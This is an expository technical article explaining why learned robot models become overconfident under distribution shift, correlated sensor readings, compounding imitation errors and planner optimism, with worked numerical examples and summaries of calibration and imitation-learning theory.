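# Why learned robot models are overconfident outside their training conditions, and why theoretical bounds do not correct it

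## The claim and the concepts it rests on

A learned robot model is a part of a robot's software that engineers fit to data instead of writing by hand. It can be a perception model that labels objects in a camera image, a dynamics model that predicts how the robot or an object will move, or a policy that chooses the next action. Many models output a probability with each answer, and the robot's other software uses it to decide whether to proceed, slow down or call a person. A model is overconfident when the probabilities it outputs are higher than its accuracy warrants.

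Suppose a robot arm picks parcels out of a bin, and a grasp predictor gives each candidate grasp a probability of success. (The figures here are invented.) In the laboratory, grasps scored at 95% succeed 95% of the time. In a warehouse, the predictor still gives the same kind of grasp a score of 95%, but only 70% succeed, so failures per thousand such grasps rise from 50 to 300. If the controller calls a person only when the score falls below 90%, it doesn't call anyone for those 300 failures, because each grasp was still scored at 95%.

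Roy, Posner and colleagues (2021), in *From Machine Learning to Robotics*, put the general form of this problem into a few sentences. The paper came out of a three-day workshop, has twenty authors from robotics and machine learning, and argues a position from existing literature without new experiments. Its claim runs as a chain:

1. Robots routinely violate the assumption that training and test data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.).
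2. The algorithms that fit and query the models are approximate.
3. Together these produce models that are often overconfident, and whose performance traditional methods can bound only loosely, if at all.
4. Robots therefore cannot "reliably know when they do not know and take appropriate remedial action."

The statement about overconfidence is empirical. It can be tested by running a model in a new place and comparing its stated probabilities with what happens. The word "often" makes it a claim about how frequently models are overconfident. The statement about generalization bounds is theoretical. These bounds are proven upper limits, holding with a stated probability, on a model's average error on new data. Checking the statement requires reading each theorem's assumptions and calculating the bound it gives for a real model.

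Neither the empirical statement nor the theoretical one implies the other. A classifier proven to err at most 10% of the time could still assign 99.9% confidence to every mistake, and a model can be well calibrated in a warehouse without a theorem to explain why. The conclusion that robots cannot detect when their predictions are unreliable rests mostly on the empirical statement. Bounds matter as a fallback, because an engineer who could prove that the warehouse failure rate stays under 10% could tolerate unreliable confidence scores on individual predictions.

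The citations are lopsided too. In support of the sentence on overconfidence and bounds, Roy and colleagues cite work on classifying road scenes, on visual navigation and on continual learning, none of it a study of error bounds. Theory appears in the next lines, in a list of attempted remedies that had left the field, in their judgement, "still no closer to a practicable solution". (Their own suggestion borrows from the psychology of fast and slow thinking.)

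### The i.i.d. assumption

Each example is a pair (x, y). For the grasp predictor, x is the image with the proposed grasp, and y is whether the grasp held. The i.i.d. assumption is that every pair, in training and in use, is drawn independently from one fixed distribution P(x, y).

Independence makes a large sample informative. If 1,000 laboratory grasps are independent and 95% of them succeed, the standard error of that rate is about 0.7 percentage points. Suppose instead that the grasps came from only 20 parcels, with 50 grasps each, and that outcomes on the same parcel have a correlation of 0.5. The usual formula for clustered samples divides the sample size by 1 + (50 − 1) × 0.5 = 25.5, so the data carry about as much information as 39 independent grasps, and the standard error rises to 3.5 points. The estimated success rate is still unbiased, but it is much less certain than it would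 be with 1,000 independent grasps.

Identical distribution guarantees that the success rate the engineers measured in the laboratory is the same quantity as the success rate in the warehouse. Without it, even a million independent laboratory grasps would give a very precise estimate of only the laboratory rate, which could differ from the rate in the warehouse.

Roy and colleagues argue that the physical world violates both parts of the assumption that data are independent and identically distributed, because it changes over time, is only partly observable, and correlates observations through more hidden factors than anyone could model. Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution a model was trained on and the distribution of its inputs in use. An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is very unlikely under the training distribution.

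### Calibration and how to measure it

A model is calibrated when predictions made with probability p come true in a fraction p of cases. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard formal version:

P(prediction correct | stated probability = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

Of 100 predictions at 0.8, about 80 should be right. No finite sample can verify the equation exactly, because p varies continuously, so practitioners sort predictions into bins and compare averages. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between stated probability and success rate, with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions:

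ECE = Σ (grasps in bin / all grasps) × |success rate in bin − mean stated probability in bin|

Here is the calculation for the grasp predictor, on 1,000 grasps in each place. To keep the arithmetic clean, it outputs only three values.

| Stated probability | Grasps | Success rate, laboratory | Gap | Success rate, warehouse | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 600 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
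| 0.85 | 300 | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| 0.75 | 100 | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.15 |

In the laboratory the ECE is 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.03 = 0.006. In the warehouse it is 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.225. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also describe the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin rather than the average. In the warehouse it is 0.25. Both measures ignore the sign of the gap, so only the table shows that the warehouse errors are all in the direction of overconfidence.

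Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) point out in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that a model that returns the overall base rate for every input is perfectly calibrated but uninformative. The laboratory success rate over all 1,000 grasps is 90%, so a predictor that always outputs 0.90 has an ECE of zero there, better than the real predictor's 0.006, but it can't help the arm choose between two grasps. The Brier score, which averages the squared difference between stated probability and outcome, also reflects how well a predictor separates successes from failures. It is 0.086 for the real predictor and 0.090 for the constant one, where lower is better. A low ECE is therefore useful only with evidence that the scores separate good cases from bad.

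### Why accuracy does not bring calibration with it

A classifier's accuracy barely constrains its confidence, because accuracy depends only on which class gets the highest score. Multiplying all of a network's logits (the raw scores that it converts into probabilities) by ten moves the probabilities towards 0 and 1 but doesn't change the ranking of the classes, so accuracy stays the same.

Training can push a network's confidence above its accuracy. Guo and colleagues compared an older 5-layer network with a 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The older network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy, while the deeper network was more accurate but had an average confidence substantially higher than its accuracy. Their explanation is that once a network classifies nearly every training example correctly, it can still lower its training loss by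 raising its confidence. In one training run, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the quality of the test probabilities got worse. These were image classifiers from 2017, and Guo and colleagues did not claim to have proved causation, but high accuracy does not by itself imply that confidence is accurate, whatever the architecture.

Temperature scaling, the remedy that worked best in their tests, rescales all logits by a single number, which engineers choose to maximize the likelihood of held-out data. This changes the model's confidence without changing its accuracy. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) relies on this property when it uses the method to remove differences in overall confidence before comparing models.

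### Why calibration on one distribution does not carry over

The probability in the definition of calibration is an average over a particular distribution of inputs. If that distribution changes, the average changes, even if the model and the physics stay the same.

A change in the mix of parcels can produce the grasp predictor's top row. Suppose that among laboratory grasps scored 0.95, nine in ten involve cardboard boxes, which the gripper always holds, and one in ten involves parcels in slippery film, which it holds half the time. The success rate is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, so the score is perfectly calibrated. In the warehouse, six in ten of the grasps with that score involve film, and the success rate falls to 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70. No individual parcel has become harder to grasp. The score was right only for the laboratory mix because the predictor gave the same score to two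 kinds of parcel with different success rates.

An engineer with enough labelled warehouse grasps could correct this by mapping 0.95 to 0.70. But the robot encounters the new mix before anyone has labelled it, and the mix may then change again. Guo and colleagues state that the recalibration methods they test assume that training, validation and test data share one distribution.

Ovadia and colleagues measured what happens when that condition fails. They trained classifiers on clean images and tested them under 80 distortions (16 types, such as blur, at 5 intensities each). On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, temperature scaling cut the median ECE across the distorted sets from 0.127 to 0.049. But at the 75th percentile, among the harder distortions, ECE was still 0.180 with scaling, against 0.288 without it. On a model that predicts clicks on advertisements, tested with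 some input categories scrambled to create shift, temperature scaling raised the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113. Temperature scaling fits a single number to clean data and applies it to every input, however unusual the input is.

Methods that average over several models held up better in most of these tests, but every method's uncertainty estimates got worse as the shift grew. None of the data came from robots, and synthetic blur is a milder shift than a change of building. The results are from 2019 and are included here as history, but they show that good calibration on i.i.d. test data is not, on its own, evidence of good calibration elsewhere.

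### Two kinds of uncertainty

*The Role of Predictive Uncertainty and Diversity in Embodied AI* (Senanayake, 2024) separates uncertainty by whether more data would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the task itself, such as the small differences between repeated readings of the same point by the same sensor. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge. In Senanayake's example, a rover building an elevation map of Mars cannot see the ground behind boulders. That ground could plausibly be flat or contain a pit two metres deep, and a view from the other side would show which.

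A single probability mixes the two. Take many models m that all fit the training data, let p_m be the success probability each assigns to a grasp, and let p be their average. The variance of the outcome then splits exactly:

p(1 − p) = average of p_m(1 − p_m) + variance of p_m across models

The first term on the right is aleatoric uncertainty and the second is epistemic. If every model gives a grasp a 50% chance of success, the aleatoric term is 0.25 and the epistemic term is 0. If half the models give it 100% and the other half 0%, the aleatoric term is 0 and the epistemic term is 0.25. The screen shows "50%" in both cases, but more grasps of that kind of parcel would improve future predictions only in the second.

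Roy and colleagues' claim concerns epistemic uncertainty. An exact Bayesian prediction would average over all plausible models, weighting each by how well it accounts for the data. Ordinary training approximates this by picking one model and discarding the rest, which also removes the disagreement term. One of the works cited for the claim, *Introspective Classification for Robot Perception* (Grimmett, Triebel and colleagues, 2015), ties this approximation directly to the i.i.d. assumption. It argues that using one model for every future prediction assumes that the model that was best on the training data will remain the best on all later data.

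In their experiment, they trained seven kinds of classifier on 400 images to tell stop signs from signs that prohibit lorries. All seven scored 1.000 on precision and recall on 400 held-out images of the same two signs, so the usual metrics gave no reason to prefer any of them. Then they showed the classifiers five signs that were in neither class, including "yield" and "keep left". Either label would be wrong for these signs, so the sensible output was close to 50–50.

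They scored the outputs by normalised entropy, which is 0 for complete certainty and 1 for an even split. LogitBoost, which selects a single model, averaged between 0.008 and 0.059 depending on the sign, which corresponds to a probability of more than 99% for one of the two wrong answers. Three classifiers from the Gaussian process family, which average over a distribution of models, scored between 0.54 and 0.93, or roughly 88% down to 65% for one answer. These results are far better, but they still show a fair amount of confidence in an answer that cannot be right.

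Random forests, which average over a sample of models, also gave uncertain outputs on most of the unseen signs. But in separate tests on traffic lights, pedestrians and cars, they were uncertain about nearly everything, including their correct answers. High uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs is useful to a robot only if it comes with low uncertainty on familiar ones. The experiment convincingly shows that classifiers with perfect test scores can behave very differently on new inputs. However, it used small classifiers with hand-designed image features, so by itself it provides little evidence about the size of a deep network's errors.

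### What counts as out-of-distribution for a generalist robot

In the road-sign example, anyone could list the training classes and see that "yield" was not among them. Such a check is harder for current robot policies. A vision-language-action (VLA) policy maps camera images and a written instruction to movements, and developers usually build it on a vision-language model pretrained on images and text from the web. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, ask what it could mean for an input to be OOD "for the internet" and describe the notion as increasingly ill-defined.

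One difficulty is that roboticists rarely see the pretraining data of the models they adopt, so they cannot measure how far an input is from it. The classical way to expose epistemic uncertainty is to train several copies of the model and measure how much they disagree, but Sinha and colleagues judge this computationally infeasible at this scale. Their paper is a research agenda and gives no figures for the computation required, but its argument implies that the methods that did best in the older experiments scale worst.

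The other part is conceptual. A VLA policy has at least two training distributions, the web data behind its vision-language model and the robot demonstrations used to train its movements. Whether an input is out-of-distribution depends on which of these it is compared with. A parcel in slippery film, for example, may be well represented in the web data and absent from the demonstrations. The policy would then name the object correctly and plan a sensible-looking grasp, but it would have no training data on how film behaves under a gripper. A detector that looks only for unfamiliar images would not flag this input. Broad pretraining plausibly leaves fewer objects unfamiliar, but it seems much less likely to help with friction and contact forces, which web images do not record.

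Sinha and colleagues therefore list three open problems: calibrating uncertainty estimates for models whose internals no one can analyse, identifying the uncertainty that matters to the task, and using it to make a decision. Asking whether the task is affected avoids the question of what the internet contains, but it requires some knowledge of outcomes, which a robot has only after it has acted. Calibration applies more clearly than OOD to models trained on internet data, because an engineer can check it using the policy's output probabilities and a record of what happened in the warehouse, without knowing what the model trained on.

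## How robot data break the i.i.d. assumption

For a robot, the i.i.d. assumption can fail in at least four ways. Conditions may change between training and use. Sensor readings may share one error that the software treats as many independent errors. A policy's small mistakes may carry it into situations its training data never covered. And a planner that searches through a learned model tends to choose actions whose value the model overestimates. In all four cases, the model can still do well on an ordinary test with held-out data, which leaves engineers no reason to distrust its confidence before the robot acts on it.

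### Conditions that change after training

*A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma et al., 2022) sorts shifts by which part of the joint distribution P(x, y) changes. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct output for each input doesn't. The paper's example is a delivery drone that flies at night with a vision model trained on daytime images. In a label shift, how often each label occurs changes, but objects with a given label look the same as before. This happens when a company takes a pedestrian detector to a country with more pedestrians. In a concept shift, the relation between input and output changes. For example, if a drone's actuators wear down, the same command produces a different motion from the one its dynamics model learned.

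All of these shifts break the assumption of identical distribution, but the samples can still be independent. How easily the robot could detect a shift depends on its type. At night the images look unusual, so a monitor could detect the change. Under label shift, each image looks ordinary, and the change is visible only in the statistics of many images. Under concept shift, the inputs can be identical to those in the training data, so they may give no sign of the change.

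A label shift can spoil calibration much as the new mix of parcels did for the grasp predictor. Suppose, with invented figures, that the detector is calibrated in the training country, where 5% of image regions contain a pedestrian. It gives one region a 2% chance of containing a pedestrian, and so a 98% chance of being clear. In the new country, 20% of regions contain a pedestrian. The odds rise by a factor of (0.20/0.80) / (0.05/0.95) = 4.75 under Bayes' rule, which makes the correct probability about 8.8%. The detector still outputs 2%, so about 88 of every 1,000 regions with that score now contain a pedestrian, instead of 20.

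Sinha, Sharma and colleagues point out that a model can do badly on rare inputs even when the training and deployment distributions match, because a finite training set holds few examples of them. They also describe models that learn the wrong cue. A household robot might recognise cookware partly by the kitchen behind it, and then fail on a pan left on a sofa. The kitchen was a good cue in the training homes, so using it would raise the model's score on a test in similar homes.

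Moving a robot from simulation to reality usually causes several distribution shifts at once. Rendered images differ from camera images, and simulated friction and contact differ from real friction and contact. The survey *Learning for Robot Decision Making under Distribution Shift* (Paudel, 2022) describes two kinds of remedy that engineers apply before deployment. Domain adaptation adds data from the target environment to the training data, which helps if such data exist. Domain randomization varies the simulator widely, in the hope that the variations will include real conditions.

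Randomization is limited because the policy needs some input that distinguishes variations calling for different actions. Varying the lighting in simulation provides such an input because the change shows in the image, but varying the strength of the motors often doesn't.

### Changes that the camera cannot show

*Probing Invisible Actuation Shifts for Test-Time Calibration of Visuomotor Policies* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies this second kind of variation. An actuation shift changes how commands turn into motion, for example when a technician retunes the controller, the network adds a delay, or someone bolts a heavier tool to the wrist. The first camera frame is the same as before the shift because the robot hasn't moved yet.

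Current policies typically output a chunk of several actions, and the robot executes the whole chunk before taking a new observation. The policy therefore chooses its first chunk with no information about the motors that will carry it out. Liu and colleagues report success rates, not confidence scores, but confidence very likely has the same problem. Given the same starting input, a policy outputs the same first actions, and any confidence score it computes from that input is also the same, whatever motors the robot has.

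Liu and colleagues tested Cosmos-Policy, a model that generates future video frames and actions together, on LIBERO-Spatial, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. It succeeded 98% of the time under normal conditions, but 15% with a controller three times as stiff and 9% with a downward force of 30 newtons on the gripper. It still succeeded 98% of the time with a delay of one control step and 92% with a delay of two, so the damage depends on the kind of hidden change.

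Their remedy is to move the arm before the task starts and measure what happens. It approximates each of the six axes of motion (three of translation, three of rotation) by a simple equation:

motion = nominal motion per unit command × gain × command (issued d steps earlier) + drift

A normal robot has a gain of 1, a delay d of 0 and no drift. The probe takes 30 steps. The robot idles for two steps, moves one axis at a time, two steps forward and two back, and then closes and opens its empty gripper. Because the commands on each axis sum to zero, any net displacement must come from drift. The method estimates the gain from the size of the response and the delay from its timing. Without changing the policy's weights, it then divides the policy's later commands by the estimated gain, adds an offset to counter the drift, and pauses after each chunk for the length of the delay.

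Liu and colleagues tested this on six changes that the training data didn't include: two of stiffness, two of load and two of delay.

| Correction applied to Cosmos-Policy | Steps before each episode | Average success over the six changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 61.0% |
| Gain only | 30 | 38.0% |
| Gain and delay | 30 | 78.0% |
| Gain, delay and drift | 30 | 89.7% |
| Random movements, read by a learned method | 30 | 66.5% |
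| Longer calibration | 500 | 71.8% |

An estimator that leaves out one of the things that can change may do more damage than having no estimator. In the "gain only" row, success under delay fell to 0%, on a robot that had managed at least 92% without any correction. With a delay, the arm's response to a forward push arrives while the probe is already commanding a backward one. The estimated gain can then be negative, which makes the correction reverse the policy's commands.

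The full method also fails in some conditions. Under the 30-newton load it reached only 65% success, and with a softer controller on another task set, LIBERO-Goal, it lowered success from 79% to 62%. It also can't handle changes outside the equation, such as a load that varies during the task. Almost all of the evidence comes from simulation. In the one real-robot test, an arm with a 200-gram payload placed a cube correctly in 4 of 10 trials without the correction and 8 of 10 with it, a difference that Liu and colleagues say isn't statistically significant (p = 0.17). The simulated losses are large enough to show that a policy can fail badly while its starting image looks normal, but there is still little evidence that a short probe solves the problem on physical robots.

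### Correlated readings counted as independent evidence

A distribution can also stay fixed while independence fails. The usual place is in the software that combines many measurements into one estimate.

Take a robot that measures its distance to a wall with 100 laser readings. Each has an error with a standard deviation of 10 cm, and the errors of any two readings have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because the map puts the wall slightly in the wrong place and every reading inherits that mistake. The correction is the same as for repeated grasps on one parcel. For n readings with standard deviation σ and correlation ρ, it makes the variance of the average

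σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

With n = 100 and ρ = 0.5, the variance of the average is 0.505σ², so its standard deviation is 0.71σ, or 7.1 cm. Software that assumes independence sets ρ to zero and computes a standard deviation of σ/√100, or 1 cm, which is about seven times too small. Its 95% interval contains the true distance about 22% of the time.

More readings make this worse. With 10,000 readings, the claimed standard deviation falls to 0.1 cm, but the true one is still 7.1 cm because averaging can't remove an error that all the readings share. The robot also can't detect the shared error from the data, because the readings agree with each other as accurate readings would.

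Roboticists have known about this for a long time. The standard beam model of a laser scanner multiplies the probabilities of the separate beams together, which is correct only if their errors are independent given the robot's position and the map. Course slides from the University of Washington (2026) list this assumption, ask for its justification, and comment "Overconfident!" Another lecture from the University of Washington notes that neighbouring beams become correlated when the angle between them is small, and warns that overconfidence in measurements can be catastrophic. Cornell (2026) lists people in the scene, errors in the map and approximations in the estimate as things that break independence, and gives the reason for assuming it anyway, which is that it makes the computation much more tractable. (State estimators have other sources of false certainty too, such as the linearization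 of curved motion models.)

One common fix is subsampling, for instance using every fourth beam. This works if the correlation between beams fades with distance. Suppose neighbouring beams have a correlation of 0.5, beams two apart 0.25, and so on, so that beams four apart have a correlation of only 0.06. With 25 such beams, the software calculates a standard deviation of 0.20σ, close to the true value of 0.21σ. But if every pair has a correlation of 0.5, as with the misplaced wall, the true standard deviation for 25 beams is 0.72σ, while the software still calculates 0.20σ. Subsampling then reduces the overconfidence from a factor of seven to about three and a half.

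Another fix is to weaken the likelihood by raising the combined probability of the readings to a power below 1, so that the software counts them as fewer readings. In the example, the 100 readings are equivalent to 100/50.5, or about two independent ones, so the right power is about 0.02. Calculating the power requires knowing the correlation, but engineers often tune it by trial instead. A related method sets a minimum probability for each beam's reading, so that a few beams blocked by a passing person can't rule out the robot's true position.

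Covariance intersection is for cases where nobody knows the correlation, such as two robots that exchange position estimates after having used some of the same data. If the estimates have covariance matrices A and B, the combined covariance C follows from

C⁻¹ = wA⁻¹ + (1 − w)B⁻¹, with w between 0 and 1.

The independence formula has the same shape but gives both terms full weight. Covariance intersection never understates the uncertainty, whatever the correlation, as long as A and B don't understate it themselves. But it is conservative. If two estimates of one distance have equal variance, the combined estimate has that same variance, so the second estimate adds nothing. The method does better when the estimates are precise in different directions. If one robot's variance is 1 from east to west and 100 from north to south, and the other's is the reverse, setting w to one half gives a variance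 of about 2 in both directions, compared with about 1 under the independence formula.

Learned perception has the same problem. A robot that watches an object from one spot may run its detector on dozens of nearly identical images. *Modelling Observation Correlations for Active Exploration and Robust Object Detection* (2014) points out that a detector's outputs are correlated through the environment, so they are not independent even when the robot's position is known. The paper combines two models of each new detection, one that treats it as independent evidence and one that treats it as dependent on earlier detections, weighted by the probability that it is independent.

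In an invented example, a detector fires on 80% of real doors and on 20% of door-like panels, and the two are equally likely at the start. The detector then fires on five frames in a row. If the frames are treated as independent, each one multiplies the odds of a door by 4, for a total factor of 1,024 and a probability of 99.9%. If all five frames are copies of one image, the odds rise only by a factor of 4, and the probability is 80%. If each frame after the first has a 20% chance of giving an independent reading and otherwise repeats the previous output, each later detection multiplies the odds by (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8) ≈ 1.14, and the final probability is 87%. To raise the probability much further, the robot would have to move and look from somewhere else.

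Plagemann, Kersting and colleagues also proposed a range-finder model that treats scans as a whole from the start. The model, called Gaussian beam processes, uses Gaussian process regression to generalize over entire scans. This takes more computation than multiplying the likelihoods of individual beams, so the independence assumption remains attractive for a robot that must update its position many times a second.

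### A policy that changes its own inputs

Imitation learning breaks the i.i.d. assumption even if the world stays fixed and the sensors are perfect. In behaviour cloning, its simplest form, engineers record an expert's situations and actions and fit a policy to predict the action from the situation. Ross and Bagnell (2010) observed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the policy's actions influence its next inputs, unlike in an ordinary prediction problem. The inputs are therefore not independent. They also differ in distribution from the training data, because the policy reaches different situations from those the expert reached.

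They showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the task's length. Let a task have T steps, each with a loss between 0 and 1, and let e be the policy's average error rate over the situations that a deterministic expert reaches.

1. Let e_t be the probability that the policy's action differs from the expert's at step t, in the situations the expert reaches at that step. The values e_1 to e_T have the average e, so they add up to eT.
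2. Until its first mistake, the policy is exactly where the expert would have been. The probability that its first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most e_t.
3. After that mistake, the training data place no limit on what happens. At worst, step t and all the steps after it cost 1 each, which makes at most T.
4. The expected extra cost is therefore at most T × (e_1 + … + e_T) = eT².

With e = 0.01 and T = 100, the limit is 100 mistakes in 100 steps, which rules nothing out. A policy can reach this limit if it always gets the first step wrong, even if it would get every later step right in the situations shown in the demonstrations. Its average error on the demonstrations is 1 in 100, but if the wrong first step knocks the part off the table, all 100 steps count as mistakes. If a policy instead has a 1% chance of error at each step and can't recover, the expected number of mistakes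 is about 37. Both policies would score 99% on held-out demonstrations, which contain no situations that follow a mistake and so can't test how a policy behaves in them.

The worst case assumes that recovery is impossible. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a better bound for tasks where recovery is possible. Suppose that the expert could take over after any single wrong action and lose at most u in total. The total loss of a policy with error rate e then exceeds the expert's by at most euT. For u = 5 and the same figures as before, the limit falls from 100 to 5. But e must now be the error rate in the situations that the policy itself reaches, which behaviour cloning never measures.

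Their algorithm, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), collects the missing data:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let this policy control the robot, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the correct action in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy, and go back to step 2.

In early rounds, the expert can make some decisions so that a poor first policy doesn't waste time in irrelevant places. After the last round, engineers keep the policy that does best on validation data. Ross and colleagues prove that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the policies performs worse than the expert by at most uT × e_N plus a constant, where e_N is the error of the best single policy on all the collected data. The main version of the proof assumes unlimited data in each round and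 a strongly convex loss.

If no available policy can imitate the expert's recoveries, e_N stays high however many rounds the engineers run, and so does the bound. On a physical robot, step 2 also lets an imperfect policy make real mistakes, and step 3 needs a person who can say what they would have done. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games and a handwriting benchmark, where mistakes do no physical damage.

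### When a longer task does not cost more

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) argue in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that much of the quadratic growth came from the analysis, though many researchers had considered it a basic weakness of behaviour cloning for more than a decade. They measure the fraction of whole runs that contain at least one disagreement with the expert, rather than mistakes per step as in the older analysis.

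The same per-step error rate can produce mistakes in very different shares of runs, depending on how the mistakes are distributed. If a policy errs independently at 1% of steps, about 63% of 100-step runs contain a mistake. If the mistakes cluster, with 50 in each of 2% of runs and none in the rest, the per-step error rate is still 1% but only 2% of runs contain a mistake. The expected loss can't exceed the share of runs with a mistake multiplied by R, the most reward that a run can earn.

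The policy and a deterministic expert follow the same path until they first choose different actions. The probability that they disagree somewhere in a run is therefore the same in the expert's runs as in the policy's own, which removes the distribution shift from the analysis. A policy that rarely disagrees with the expert anywhere along the expert's runs will rarely go off course in its own, and the demonstrations are enough to check this.

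What remains is to make the run-level disagreement small. Foster and colleagues prove that training with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy for giving low probability to the expert's action, does this. For n demonstrated runs and a finite set Π of candidate policies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

loss relative to the expert ≤ 8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n

The number of steps, T, doesn't appear in the formula. If the maximum total reward, R, is fixed, say at 1 for finishing the task, a longer task needs no more demonstrations. If each step can earn up to 1, then R = T and the loss grows in proportion to T, not T².

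Three conditions have to hold. The set Π must contain the expert's policy (Foster and colleagues also treat the case where it doesn't, but not in depth). The policy must use the same parameters at every step, as nearly all practical ones do. If each step had a separate policy, log|Π| would grow with T and the old penalty would return. The expert must also be deterministic. If the expert acts partly at random and there is reward at every step, the quadratic requirement returns in the worst case.

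Under the favourable conditions, Foster and colleagues also show that DAgger and similar methods can't do better in general than behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss. They say that DAgger's practical benefits are probably real, but that the theoretical assumptions are too coarse to explain them. In their experiments on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, they scaled the reward to a fixed total, and the shortfall in reward relative to the expert stayed flat or fell slightly as the task got longer.

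### Why continuous actions are different

Most robots' actions are real numbers, such as joint angles or velocities. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that with such actions, the imitation error can grow exponentially with the length of the task. This can happen even when the expert is smooth and deterministic and the system is so stable that the effect of any disturbance shrinks exponentially, with or without the expert in control.

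The paper's main theorem constructs a family of such problems in which a learner can reduce its error on the expert's situations to a small value ε. For any learning method that returns a smooth, deterministic policy, there is a problem in the family on which the policy's error in deployment is at least a constant times 1.05^T × ε, up to a cap that depends on how smooth the policy is. The factor 1.05^T is about 130 for T = 100 and above 17,000 for T = 200. The bound still holds if the policy adds random noise that doesn't depend on the situation. It also holds if offline reinforcement learning replaces behaviour cloning, because the theorem applies whatever method produced the policy.

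A simplified example shows where the instability comes from. Let x be a small sideways drift of the arm, and let u be the sideways command. In one world the next drift is 0.9x + u, and in another it is 0.9x − u, for example because the axis has the opposite sign. With no command, the drift shrinks by a tenth at each step in both worlds. The expert in the first world uses u = −0.5x, which reduces the drift to 0.4x. In the second world the same rule increases it to 1.4x, so a drift of 1 mm grows to about 29 mm after ten steps. Because the demonstrations contain no drift, a learner can't tell from them which world the robot is in.

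In this toy case the learner could leave the drift uncorrected. The difficult part of the proof is ruling that out, which Simchowitz and colleagues do by building systems in which no smooth policy can match the expert in the demonstrated situations and also stay safe in both worlds.

This seems to contradict the earlier results, but the theorems assume different things about what the learner can achieve.

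| Result | Error that must be small | Main conditions | Effect of task length T |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ross and Bagnell | Chance of a different action at a step | None on recovery | Cost up to eT² |
| Foster and colleagues | Chance of any different action in a run | Deterministic expert among the candidates, shared parameters, logarithmic loss | No factor beyond the total reward R |
| Simchowitz and colleagues | Average distance from the expert's action | Continuous actions, unknown dynamics, smooth and deterministic policy | Exponential in the worst case, up to a cap |

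The bounds of Ross and Bagnell and of Foster and colleagues both require the policy to choose exactly the expert's action most of the time. This is realistic when there are twenty possible actions, but when the action is a real number, a policy may come within a thousandth of a degree of the expert every time and never match it. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that, for a simple class of functions, a learner with n examples can reduce its average distance from the expert to about 1/n while its chance of a mismatch stays at 100%. Putting a mismatch rate of e = 1 into the bound eT² gives T², which is worthless. Rounding actions to a grid makes exact matches possible again, but the rounding error can grow exponentially.

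All three results can therefore be true together. The walking-robot experiment is also consistent with the exponential bound, because the bound establishes only that some systems are bad, and the experiment found that length did no harm on one benchmark. How often real manipulation tasks resemble the bad systems is an empirical question that these theorems don't settle.

Two of the ways around the exponential bound are already common in robot learning. One is action chunking, where the policy commits to several actions before its next observation. In the toy example, the system is stable on its own, so the drift shrinks if the robot doesn't react to it for eight steps. The other is a diffusion policy, which generates actions by a random process that can vary with the situation in complicated ways. When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated one of their hard systems, plain behaviour cloning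 built up large errors, a diffusion policy did better, and chunks of four or eight actions improved it further. Yet sending no commands, or random ones, eventually beat every learned policy, because the errors started larger but didn't build up.

Chunking relies on the system being stable when left alone. If the dynamics may be unstable, as with a robot that has to balance, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that no method can avoid the exponential growth in error by learning from expert runs alone. Better data help in some of these cases. Simple behaviour cloning works when the expert's corrections stabilize the system and the demonstrations spread widely enough around the ideal path. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies the two interventions in its title, on the grounds that changing the learning procedure alone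 can't avoid the problem. Chunking has a drawback in the setting of the previous sections, though, because a robot that executes eight actions without new observations takes longer to detect a payload or a stiff controller.

### Planning through a learned model

Some robots learn a dynamics model instead of imitating an expert. They use the model to predict the outcomes of many candidate actions, then execute the action with the best predicted outcome. This search breaks the assumption of identical distribution, because engineers test the model on actions from a log, but the robot uses it on actions that the planner selected for their predicted outcomes. The planner tends to select both good actions and actions whose outcomes the model overestimates.

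For example, suppose two actions are each worth 70 points, and the model's estimate for each is independently 60 or 80 with equal probability. The estimates are right on average, but the planner chooses the action with the higher estimate. That estimate is 80 in three cases out of four, and 60 only when both estimates are low. The average prediction for the chosen action is therefore 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 60 = 75, which is 5 points more than the action is worth.

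The gap grows with the size of the search. The averages below assume that all actions are again worth 70 and that the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points.

| Candidate actions | Average prediction for the chosen action | True value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 70.0 | 70 |
| 10 | 77.7 | 70 |
| 100 | 82.5 | 70 |
| 1,000 | 86.2 | 70 |

Planning is still worthwhile when the actions differ in value. If their true values vary around 70 with a standard deviation of 10, the action with the highest predicted value out of 100 has an average prediction of 98 and an average true value of about 92. The planner overestimates this action by about 6 points, but the action is still much better than a random one. The harm from overestimation therefore depends on the size of the model's errors relative to the true differences between actions.

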